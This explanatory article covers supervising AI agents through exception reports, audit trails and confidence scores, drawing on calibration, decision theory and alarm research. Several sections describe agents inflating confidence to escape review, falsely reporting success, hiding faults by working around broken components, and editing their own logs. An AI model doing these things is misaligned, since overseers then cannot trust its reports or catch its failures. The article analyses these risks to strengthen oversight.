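# Human oversight of AI agents through exception reports, audit trails and self-reported confidence

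## What it means to supervise work one did not do

Human oversight of AI agents means checking, correcting and taking responsibility for what they do. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. Many runs finish with nobody watching, so the person responsible for the result has to judge it from the notices the agent raised, a record of the run, and an estimate of how likely the work is to be right. The question is whether a person who looks mainly at what the agent flags will find the work that went wrong.

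### One task, an hour later

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer who has to fix an error in her company's authentication service, the program that checks who is logging in. Before she delegates the job to a coding agent, she asks for the chance of success and gets an estimate of 72%. A second agent, which monitors the first as it works, estimates 78%. Another agent reviews the finished patch and estimates 92%. Finally, an adversarial reviewer estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

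Suppose she goes to a meeting instead of following along, and comes back an hour later. She finds a summary, a long trace (the step-by-step record of the agent's actions, tool calls and results) and perhaps one of those percentages.

The summary is a work report, the agent's own account of what it did and achieved. The supervisor can read it in two minutes, but it can only be as good as the agent's understanding of the problem. If the agent misread the bug, the summary will clearly describe a fix for the wrong bug.

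The trace would let her catch that, but reviewing it takes effort. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) lists what current systems show users: the planned steps, a text description of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, citations, and screenshots. The researchers watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that works in a web browser. Eight wanted to leave it running, do something else and come back to review. Nine complained that the material was wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps, and one said that after missing the moment "it's hard for me to go back". Four concentrated on the final result rather than the trace. Another four looked further only when something in the output seemed off, which is a sensible way to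 save time but doesn't help them catch a wrong answer that looks right.

The supervisor can read the percentage at a glance. Producing it costs little. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, an ordinary review of a patch cost $0.23 on average, and a review with instructions to look for bugs cost $0.52. The number's value is harder to judge. One failed patch does not prove that the 92% estimate was wrong, since patches with an accurate 92% estimate still fail about one time in twelve. But none of the four figures gave her a reason to open the patch.

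### Exception reports, audit trails and stated confidence

An exception report is a notice that a case departs from the routine and needs a person's attention. Cases without one go through unchecked. The agent can write the report itself, for example when it stops because it could not reproduce a bug. A separate model can read the agent's trace and report a problem. A fixed rule can hold every change to the payment code for a person to review. The machines and services the agent runs on can also report a failed test or a refused permission. The source matters because the agent can report only the trouble it noticed, while a rule can catch trouble the agent missed, but only if somebody foresaw it.

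An audit trail is a record that an organisation keeps and protects so that someone else can later reconstruct and check what happened. Entries are made during the work and mostly read afterwards. The infrastructure should normally record them, since a log the agent keeps itself is closer to a work report with timestamps.

Stated confidence is the probability of success that an agent gives when asked. The estimate can come from the agent doing the work or from a separate one, and its use depends on when it is given. Before the work, it helps the engineer decide whether to delegate at all. During the work, a falling estimate could justify stopping a run that is likely to fail. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. After the work, the engineer can set a threshold, accept results that score above it and send the rest to a reviewer, which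 makes the estimate a form of exception report.

Approving every step is different because a person reviews each action before it takes effect, and so can prevent damage that a trace would only record. But that person has to stay available while the agent works. Even the agents that only reviewed a patch for Kaddour and colleagues took about thirteen steps on average, so step-by-step approval would mean about thirteen interruptions to obtain one percentage. Magentic-UI falls between these approaches. The user can edit the plan beforehand and take over the browser at any time, and must approve irreversible actions.

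Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish settings where a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect from settings where the output is the final action. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Supervision by exception combines the two settings, because a person reviews only the flagged tasks and the agent's output is final on the rest.

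### Where the ideas come from

The exception report is older than computers. *Shop Management* (1911), which the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor first presented as a paper in June 1903, describes a manager "fairly swamped at his desk" by incoming paper, every sheet of which he thinks he should initial. Under Taylor's exception principle, the manager receives only condensed reports that compare results with past averages or standards. An assistant goes through these reports and points out the exceptions, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager is then free to think about policy and to study the "character and fitness of the important men under him".

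Some features of Taylor's system are lost when an agent flags its own work. Taylor had an assistant mark the exceptions in other people's work. The reports covered every element of the business, so the manager saw a summary of the routine work as well as the exceptions. Unusually good results also counted as exceptions. By that standard, tests that all pass at the first attempt on a hard task would deserve a look, but an agent has no obvious reason to report them.

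The term "audit trail" comes from accounting. *In-Line Electronic Accounting, Internal Control and Audit Trail*, a booklet that the accounting firm Price Waterhouse wrote for IBM, covers the 305 RAMAC, an early business computer with disk storage. The machine could process a customer's order, reduce the stock, print the invoice and charge the account in one uninterrupted run, and each new balance erased the old one. The intermediate records that clerks used to check had disappeared. An audit trail was the means of tracing a summary figure back to the details and documents behind it. The booklet also gives a good early example of an exception report. When an order took a customer over the credit limit, the machine left the customer's record unchanged and marked the invoice for the Credit Department.

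Computer security adopted the term "audit trail" and added a concern about tampering. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), a US Defense Department publication, defines the trail as records that help trace a transaction forward to the reports it fed and a report back to its sources. Each entry records the time, the user, the type of event, whether it succeeded, and the object it touched. The guide also requires protection against unauthorised changes, and recommends that the administrator and the auditor be different people so that security does not rest on "a single, unaccountable individual". The same concern applies to an AI agent with permission to edit its own logs.

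NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards institute, compared an audit trail to an insurance policy, which an organisation maintains but does not use until something goes wrong. It added that even the best trail is of limited value without timely review, and that trails add computing overhead and take time, both to analyse the records and to investigate anything that looks odd.

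The remaining predecessor is the study of people in charge of partly automated machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. The field calls the operator's job supervisory control, which *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy) defines as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that are otherwise automatic. The engineer who went to her meeting initiated the work but did not monitor it, and any adjustments she makes now come after the fact.

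### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence figures can be good in two ways. They are well calibrated if they match actual success rates, so that about 80% of the tasks given 80% succeed. They discriminate well if successes tend to get higher figures than failures, whatever the exact values. An agent's figures can have either quality without the other.

| | Stated on the 7 successes | Stated on the 3 failures | ECE | AUROC |
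|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% each | 70% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 95% each | 85% each | 0.29 | 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, with 0 as a perfect score. To compute it, sort the tasks into groups by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and actual success rate, and average the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the tasks:

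ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate_b − average confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total number of tasks. Agent A's tasks form a single group with 70% stated confidence and a 70% success rate, so its error is 0. Agent B has a gap of 0.05 on seven tasks and 0.85 on three, so its error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29.

AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs. Agent B ranks all 21 correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Agent A ties on every pair, and a tie conventionally counts as half, so its AUROC is 0.5. If one of Agent B's failures had scored 95% instead of 85%, seven of its pairs would be ties and its AUROC would drop to 17.5/21, or about 0.83.

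With Agent A, the engineer knows that about three tasks in ten have failed, but not which ones. Agent B's numbers are badly inflated, but the three lowest belong to the three failed tasks. If she reviews everything below 80%, she will check all ten of Agent A's tasks and none of Agent B's, so all three of B's failures will go through. She can use B's ranking only after comparing enough of its past figures with outcomes to learn that 85% from this agent is a bad sign.

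That kind of correction, called recalibration, replaces each stated figure with the success rate that past results support. It can fully correct Agent B's figures but can't improve Agent A's, because equal figures remain equal after recalibration. Poor discrimination is therefore the more serious defect for someone who wants to find the failures.

A single score can hide the difference between calibration and discrimination. The Brier score, which combines the two, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Agent A scores 0.21 and Agent B about 0.22, even though the two agents call for opposite treatment. Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability, but they also report calibration and discrimination separately, and those figures are more informative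 here. Among 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the recent ones were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on a set of simulated customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks with web browsing and file handling, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

Real agents can behave somewhat like Agent B. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and with all three, the stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate. The paper recommends using the scores for ranking and recalibrating them before reading them as probabilities.

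### Three conditions

A person can supervise an agent's work through its flags only if the flagged tasks go wrong more often than the others, and by enough to justify checking them first. This applies whether the agent writes an exception report or gives its confidence as a percentage.

The person also has to act well on the signal, which means opening the task, finding the fault in a trace of work she did not watch, and deciding correctly what to do about it. Too many flags can make her fail, just as too few can. NIST warned in 1997 that when a system marks too many events as suspicious, administrators may spend undue time reconstructing them and questioning people.

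Supervision also has to catch silent failures, which raise no flag and pass the visible checks. Neither a better threshold nor a more attentive reviewer of flagged cases will catch them. Price Waterhouse listed "control by exception" as one technique among several, alongside systematic sampling of individual items and comparison with totals worked out independently from the source documents. The engineer's equivalents would be a random selection of the unflagged tasks and tests that the agent did not write. Without checks like these, she never learns how the unflagged tasks turned out, and she can't tell whether a long run with few flags means that the agent was reliable or that its failures went unflagged.

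## What theory says about checking only the flagged cases

### The review rule

A supervisor who cannot read everything has to compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. Suppose that a missed failure costs L, that a review costs c, and that the reviewer finds a failure, if there is one, with probability d. Let p be the true chance that the agent's work is right. Accepting the work unread has an expected cost of (1 − p)·L. Reviewing it costs c, plus L whenever the work is wrong and the reviewer misses the fault, which comes to c + (1 − p)·(1 − d)·L. Reviewing is the cheaper choice when

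(1 − p)·d·L > c

which is the same as p < 1 − c/(d·L).

Suppose a review takes $20 of the software engineer's time and a failed patch costs $400 to fix. If she finds every failure (d = 1), she should review whenever p is below 0.95. If she finds only 40% of them, she should review only when p is below 0.875, because each review prevents less expected loss. On a task with p = 0.9, a perfect review prevents $40 of expected loss, while a 40% review prevents only $16, which is less than the $20 it costs.

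*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for a reviewer who makes no mistakes. In its model, an agent makes a prediction and then either acts on it or sends the case to a person. The optimal policy is to send the person every case where the prediction's chance of being right is below 1 − c/L.

The idea comes from pattern recognition, where engineers call it the reject option. A program that sorts inputs into classes may decline to answer when it is too unsure. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out the best rule for declining and how errors fall as rejections rise. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits him with the version based on penalties for errors and rejections.

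Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates. Suppose lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.94 lets through 100 more tasks. Each has a chance of success between those two figures, so five or six of them will fail. Adding up such steps gives the total number of failures without anyone checking an outcome, but the total is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. For a coding agent, that might mean a stricter threshold on the kinds of task where its confidence is too high.

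### A stated 0.96 and a true 0.60

The rule depends on the true p, but the engineer has only the stated one. Suppose the agent states 0.96 when the truth is 0.60. She compares an expected loss of $16 with a $20 review and leaves the task closed, apparently saving $4. The true expected loss is $160, so skipping a perfect review costs her $140 on average. Even a review that finds only 40% of failures would have reduced her expected cost to $116, including the $20 for the review.

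DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the stated figures always raises the expected cost, because it moves the threshold. If an agent overstates every figure by 0.36, its work clears the 0.95 mark whenever the true chance is at least 0.59. The engineer then reviews only the work below 0.59, while believing she reviews everything below 0.95.

She could subtract a constant bias once she knew it, but real biases may vary. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred self-assessed accuracy from how often the models passed cases to a person. For GPT-5-mini, it averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%. But it ranged from 38 points below actual accuracy on some loan applications to 27 points above it on some judgements about toxic comments.

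If the agent decides for itself what to flag, the threshold is hidden too. The same researchers told eight models how accurate a simple statistical rule was on each kind of case, then looked for the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, so two models from the same company would send a supervisor very different amounts of work. In a test where the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for an escalation, the right threshold was 75%. GPT-5-mini chose correctly in 65% of cases with minimal reasoning and no mention of the penalties, and in 87% with more reasoning and the penalties stated.

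Training helped more. The researchers taught a small Qwen model to write out the expected-cost sum. When given the accuracy figure, it then chose correctly almost every time, including on a type of decision it had not trained on. Without that figure, the model made up its own, and its score fell to about 84%. The arithmetic of the review rule is evidently teachable, and the hard part is finding p.

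### Quick checks and busy reviewers

The reviewer partly chooses c and d, which we have treated as fixed so far. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on AI-written drafts, counting each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. Nine lookups covered every line and took 27 minutes, so a full check saved more time than it took if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts were defective. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted defects with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

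By those figures, a quick look with one lookup saves an average of 0.32 × 600 = 192 minutes per defective draft, so it saves time overall once about 1.6% of drafts are defective. At a defect rate of 3%, the engineer would do best to look briefly at every draft, although fully checking every draft would take more time than it saved. The percentages are rough because there were only 25 defective drafts at each level of effort.

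Reviewing a task also delays every task waiting behind it, a cost that the reviewer's salary does not capture. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds this waiting cost to the cost of a review, c. If a busy week raises c from $20 to $40, the engineer's threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and she should check less. More failures then get through, because the agent's work is no better that week, but under this rule stopping them would have cost more in delays to other tasks.

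### A queue of 1,000 tasks

Suppose the engineer has 1,000 finished tasks, 100 of which failed. Her flags have a false-alarm rate of 10%, so they also mark 90 of the 900 successful tasks.

If the flags catch 80 of the failures, she reviews 170 tasks and misses 20 failures among the other 830, a rate of 2.4%. If the flags catch only 28, she reviews 118 tasks and misses 72 failures among the other 882, or 8.2%. If she had picked those 118 tasks at random, the failure rate among the rest would have stayed at about 10%, so the weaker flags reduce it by less than two percentage points. Treated as a score with two values, the stronger flags have an AUROC of 0.85 and the weaker ones 0.59.

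*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a lightweight screening model that decides what a language model should review again, gives the general formula for the share of all work that is wrong and still passes: the failure rate times (1 − detection rate). With the 10% failure rate used here, that share is 2% at a detection rate of 80% and 7.2% at a detection rate of 28%. False alarms do not affect this share, so reducing them saves reviewing time but does not by itself find more failures. The paper also notes that the failure rate has to be measured on natural work, since a test with planted errors contains whatever share of errors the tester put in.

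With the same $20 and $400 as before, the total cost of each policy is:

| Policy | Tasks reviewed | Cost if reviews find every failure | Cost if reviews find 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | $20,000 | $44,000 |
| Review flags that catch 80% | 170 | $11,400 | $30,600 |
| Review flags that catch 28% | 118 | $31,160 | $37,880 |

For a perfect reviewer, following the weaker flags costs over $11,000 more than opening every task, because an unflagged task has only a 91.8% chance of being right. That is below the 95% threshold in her review rule, so she should open it too. With the stronger flags, an unflagged task has a 97.6% chance of being right, so she can leave it unopened. Checking only the flagged cases therefore makes sense if the flags are accurate enough that unflagged tasks meet the threshold.

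For the reviewer who finds 40% of failures, the threshold is 0.875 and both sets of flags are worth following. Reviewing everything is the worst policy in the table for her, because she spends most of her time on good work and still misses 60 of the 100 failures.

She can't tell from the flagged tasks alone which kind of flags she has. About 47% of the stronger flags and 24% of the weaker ones mark real failures, but these percentages depend on the false-alarm rate as well as on the share of failures flagged. If the weaker flags had a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 10%, she would review 37 tasks, find that 28 of them had failed, and probably conclude that the system was excellent, even though another 72 failures would remain among the unflagged tasks.

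### Why rescaling does not improve the ranking

The engineer can save a lot of money by recalibrating, or rescaling, inflated figures against past results before she applies the review rule. Suppose an agent states 0.96 on all 1,000 tasks. If she takes that figure at face value, she reviews none of them and loses $40,000. If she rescales it to 0.90, she reviews all of them for $20,000. But as with Agent A, she still can't tell which tasks to skip.

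In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) study classifiers that answer only when their confidence score is above a threshold. For any share of cases accepted, the paper compares such a classifier's accuracy with that of a perfect ranking, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. In the queue, a perfect ranking could accept 882 tasks with no failures, while the weaker flags let 72 failures through.

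A rescaling that preserves order gives the tasks more accurate scores but leaves the same 882 at the top, with the same 72 failures among them. Calibration affects how many tasks she reviews, because it determines where a dollar threshold falls, but which tasks she reviews depends on the ranking.

On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of labelled pictures, Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single constant. It greatly improved calibration but left the distance from a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Temperature scaling can change the order of cases when there are several possible answers, so it can improve the ranking slightly. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking most. Sorting scores into a few bins can make the ranking worse, because all the cases in a bin end up tied.

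Most of these tests used image classifiers, but the argument about order applies to any score. To get a better ranking, the engineer needs new evidence about the individual task, such as a test the agent did not write. She also has to keep checking that her corrections still hold. In the tests, rankings got further from perfect as the test images became less like the training images, and a coding agent's ranking may well get worse in the same way when it moves to an unfamiliar codebase.

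### Rewarding honest figures

Rescaling corrects a confidence figure after the agent has stated it. Another approach is to reward the forecaster for stating accurate figures, whether that forecaster is a person earning a bonus or a model in training. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no statement has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse one.

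The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is strictly proper. If the forecaster believes that the chance of success is p and states q, her expected penalty is

p·(1 − q)² + (1 − p)·q² = p·(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on what she states, and the second is zero only when q = p. If her belief is 0.60, her expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.60 and about 0.37 for stating 0.96.

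*Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists the absolute difference as another possible loss beside the Brier score, which squares the difference. Without the squaring, a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% but only 0.40 for stating 100%. Training an agent on the absolute difference would therefore teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

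The review rule depends on a supervisor's ratio of review cost to failure cost, which is 5% for the engineer. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, a proper score amounts to a weighted average over all such ratios, and the Brier score weights them equally. The engineer cares mostly about confidence figures near 0.95, since she will review a task at 0.3 or 0.5 regardless. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, puts about five times as much weight on a 5% ratio as on a 50% one, but it gives an infinite penalty when a task fails after a stated confidence of 100%.

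All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, drops that assumption. In his example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. An ordinary proper score may no longer keep her honest, because she also gains if her forecast leads the mayor to rent the hall. Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, which sets a payment that, added to her private gain, makes honesty her best choice. To design the rule exactly, the mayor has to know how much the forecaster stands to gain.

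An agent whose training favours finishing without an interruption is in a similar position. Exaggerating its confidence from 0.90 to 0.95 avoids the engineer's review and adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected Brier penalty. The agent therefore gains from exaggerating if the reward for avoiding review is more than 0.0025 on the same scale. Going from 0.60 to 0.95 adds 0.1225, about fifty times as much, so the pressure to exaggerate is greatest in cases just below the threshold. Boutilier likewise finds that the incentives for honest reporting need to be strongest near the points where the decision changes.

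### When it is safe to check only bad reports

Checking only the bad reports works in a well-known economic model. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers an investor and a firm's owner, who alone can see the firm's earnings. The investor can learn the truth through an audit, but audits cost money. In the best contract with fixed audit rules, the owner either pays a set sum without an audit, or declares that earnings are too low, is audited and pays less. An ordinary loan with bankruptcy works roughly this way.

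Suppose the set sum is $100. An owner who has earned $150 might want to claim to have earned less than $100, but that claim always triggers an audit. An owner who has earned $60 could claim to have earned enough, but would then owe the full $100. Nobody gains from a false good report, so the investor can safely leave good reports unchecked.

The owner will report truthfully only if two conditions hold. All unaudited reports must cost her the same amount, or she would always choose the cheapest. A truthful bad report must also cost her less than the set sum, even after adding the cost of the audit, or she would not report that she was in trouble.

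Supervision of an agent by exception usually fails on both counts. The agent loses nothing by reporting success, and training often rewarded it for doing so. Reporting an exception brings questions, delay and perhaps a lower rating. The incentive here is therefore to report success falsely, and nobody checks reports of success. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training that rewards claims of success can by itself make false ones more common.

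Something therefore has to take the place of the $100. One option is to demand evidence that is hard to produce if the claim is false, such as a pass on tests that the agent can't edit. Another is a penalty combined with random checks. Suppose a false success report is worth G to the agent if it goes unnoticed and costs it F if a check exposes it, and suppose the supervisor checks a random share r of the success reports. The false report doesn't pay if

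r·d·F > (1 − r·d)·G

With a penalty nine times the gain, r·d has to be above 10%. A reviewer who finds every failure would then need to check just over one success report in ten, and one who finds 40% of failures would need to check just over one in four. Townsend showed that random audits can do better than fixed ones, because the threat of an audit keeps the owner honest with fewer audits. He notes that audits can become very rare if the penalties can be severe enough.

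It is less clear what a penalty means for an AI agent. During training it can be a lower reward. For a deployed model it has to be something like switching to a competitor, which affects the agent's behaviour only if the developer responds. Deterrence also can't help with mistakes the agent hasn't noticed. In Townsend's model, the owner always knows what the firm earned and audits never err, but an agent that has misread the bug will report success in good faith, whatever the penalty.

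### Random checks of unflagged work

Random checks also find honest mistakes, and they are the direct way to measure how many failures the flags miss. Suppose the engineer has the weaker flags, opens 100 of the 882 unflagged tasks at random and finds eight failures. She can estimate that all 882 contain about 71. The flags caught 28 failures, so they are catching about 28% of the total. The check costs her $2,000, and she could not have got that estimate from the flagged tasks alone, however carefully she checked them.

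A sample with no failures is informative if it is large enough. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n, provided n is above 30. For 300 checks with no failures, the limit is 1%. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of finding no failures in 300 checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it would be lower at any higher failure rate. Small samples can easily miss failures. Thirty random checks of unflagged cases would find none about 7% of the time with the weaker flags and nearly half the time with the stronger ones.

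The bound covers only failures that the check can find. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the search was. If the engineer can find 40% of failures, 300 clean checks put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of failures she can find and 2.5% on the rate of all failures.

She also should not use the upper limit in the review rule as if it were her best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that this kind of caution can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose a failure costs $4,000 and a review costs $20, so that a perfect reviewer should open any task with more than a 0.5% chance of having failed. If she used the 1% limit, she would review every task. If the true rate were 0.1%, each $20 review would prevent only $4 of expected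 loss.

The theory of decision markets offers another argument for random checks. In these markets, experts forecast what each possible action would lead to, and a decision maker then picks one. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that only forecasts about the chosen action can be scored, which distorts the experts' incentives. An agent's stated confidence in a task likewise can't be scored if nobody opens the task and its failure never comes to light. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the known remedy, which is to give every action some chance of being chosen and adjust the rewards accordingly. The chance can be small, but then the rewards vary widely. If the engineer checks one kind of task 1% of the time, each one she opens has to count as a hundred, so a single unlucky draw can swing the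 result.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated two ways of using AI flags in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. In one, staff reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged. In the other, unflagged cases could still go through ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target with flags alone and 25 with the combination. When it flagged all of those errors, the numbers were 21 and 27. Flags alone still did worse because the AI could not detect some types of error. In the combination, flagged cases got no second review, so any error that the reviewer failed to correct stayed in. These results come from a model with assumed rates, but they show that outcomes can depend heavily on what happens to unflagged cases.

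### What the models assume away

A reviewer can break good work, which the review rule does not account for. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends counting the correct results that reviewers change unnecessarily, alongside the errors they catch and the errors they accept. Suppose the engineer finds every failure but spoils 2% of the good patches she opens, and each spoiled patch costs $400. Her threshold then drops from 0.95 to about 0.93.

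The rule also uses one value of d for every task. A fault that misled the agent and passed the visible tests is probably also harder than average for a person to spot. If so, a detection rate measured on flagged failures, where the reviewer knows something may be wrong, will be too high for silent ones. Experiments on reviewers are needed to measure by how much.

The analysis so far has also assumed the same loss, L, for every failure, so a spelling mistake in a help page counts as much as a security hole in the login service. The rule also works when L varies. If a review costs $20 and a failure could cost $40,000, a perfect reviewer should check anything with less than a 99.95% chance of being right. No agent's confidence figures are likely to be reliable at that level of precision, so always reviewing work of this kind is safer than using a confidence threshold.

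Finally, the 300 clean checks count as 300 pieces of evidence only if the tasks succeed or fail independently. Lonkar makes the same point about pages from one document and invoices from one supplier. A coding agent that misunderstands how a repository handles passwords may repeat the mistake in every task there. In the extreme case, all the tasks in a repository succeed or fail together. If the 300 tasks come from ten repositories, the engineer then has only ten independent observations, and ten clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

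## Evidence from alarm systems and breast-cancer screening

The review rule assumes that the reviewer opens every task it requires her to open and that her chance of finding a fault stays the same. Control rooms, cockpits and hospitals have used alarms for decades, and researchers have measured how people there respond to them.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the human operator's problems instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who typically has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. Both tasks become harder when a machine does the routine work.

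Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails, and operators don't closely monitor a system that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't guarantee that they'll pay attention, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

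Taking over is difficult because the operator doesn't know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to an alarm hasn't had that preparation. The software engineer who opens a flagged task after her meeting is similarly unprepared, although a patch can usually wait while she reads. Her skills may also fade if the agent does most of the coding. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

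She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the situation is beyond control, and concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A coding agent can hide a fault in the same way when it works around a broken component. The agent finishes the task, and the only sign of the fault is in the trace.

### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, covers two problems that later research documented. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, typically while busy with other tasks, and so missing its faults. Automation bias means giving too much weight to a decision aid. It leads to errors of omission, when people overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. The review found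 both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "complacency" because it suggests a lazy operator, when the errors may often come from complex decision-making under uncertainty. The queue of 1,000 tasks supports this objection, since with the stronger flags, opening the unflagged tasks was not worth the time. Anyone who later found one of the 20 missed failures might call the engineer complacent. Telling her to be more careful would not have helped much, but scheduled random checks would have.

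### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when there is an alarm, and reliance means holding back when there is none. Ideally, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of cases without an alarm that are fine. For the stronger flags in the queue, the positive predictive value is 47% and the negative predictive value is 97.6%.

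*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) points out that both values also depend on how common failures are. If the agent improved until only 1% of its tasks failed, while the flags still caught 80% of failures and marked 10% of successes, only about 7% of flags would mark actual failures. The same flags therefore become less believable as the agent improves.

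Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how false alarms and missed faults affect people. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a fault in half of the 80 recorded trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 faults but also sounded falsely 32 times. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

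False alarms reduced compliance. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real fault after it sounded, longer than the 0.91 seconds taken by students with no alarm on the corresponding trials and the 0.41 seconds taken by students with a perfect alarm. Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded in 0.37 seconds when it sounded, but they relied on its silence less, watching the gauge more and tracking the target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm. False alarms reduced reliance too, since students in that group also tracked the target less accurately while the alarm was silent.

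The students with the miss-prone alarm overlooked only 5% of the faults it missed. That is encouraging, but the researchers had told them which kind of error to expect, and the screen showed them after every trial whether they were right. People can learn to distrust an alarm's silence only if they find out about its misses, and the engineer gets no immediate feedback after accepting a bad patch.

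Each faulty alarm in that experiment made only one kind of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested systems that made both. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, and in some blocks of trials a red or green cue before each image indicated whether the digit was there. Making the green cues more accurate did not change how far students followed the red ones. But when only 75% of red cues were right, students gave no weight to the green cues, even though 90% of these were right. Students did rely on equally accurate green cues when 95% of red cues were right.

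An engineer whose flags are nearly always real may likewise come to trust the unflagged tasks too much.

### Ignoring alarms that are often false

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had 138 students do a demanding hand-eye task while alarms went off (*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 1995). Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, for example by answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% tended to answer all or none.

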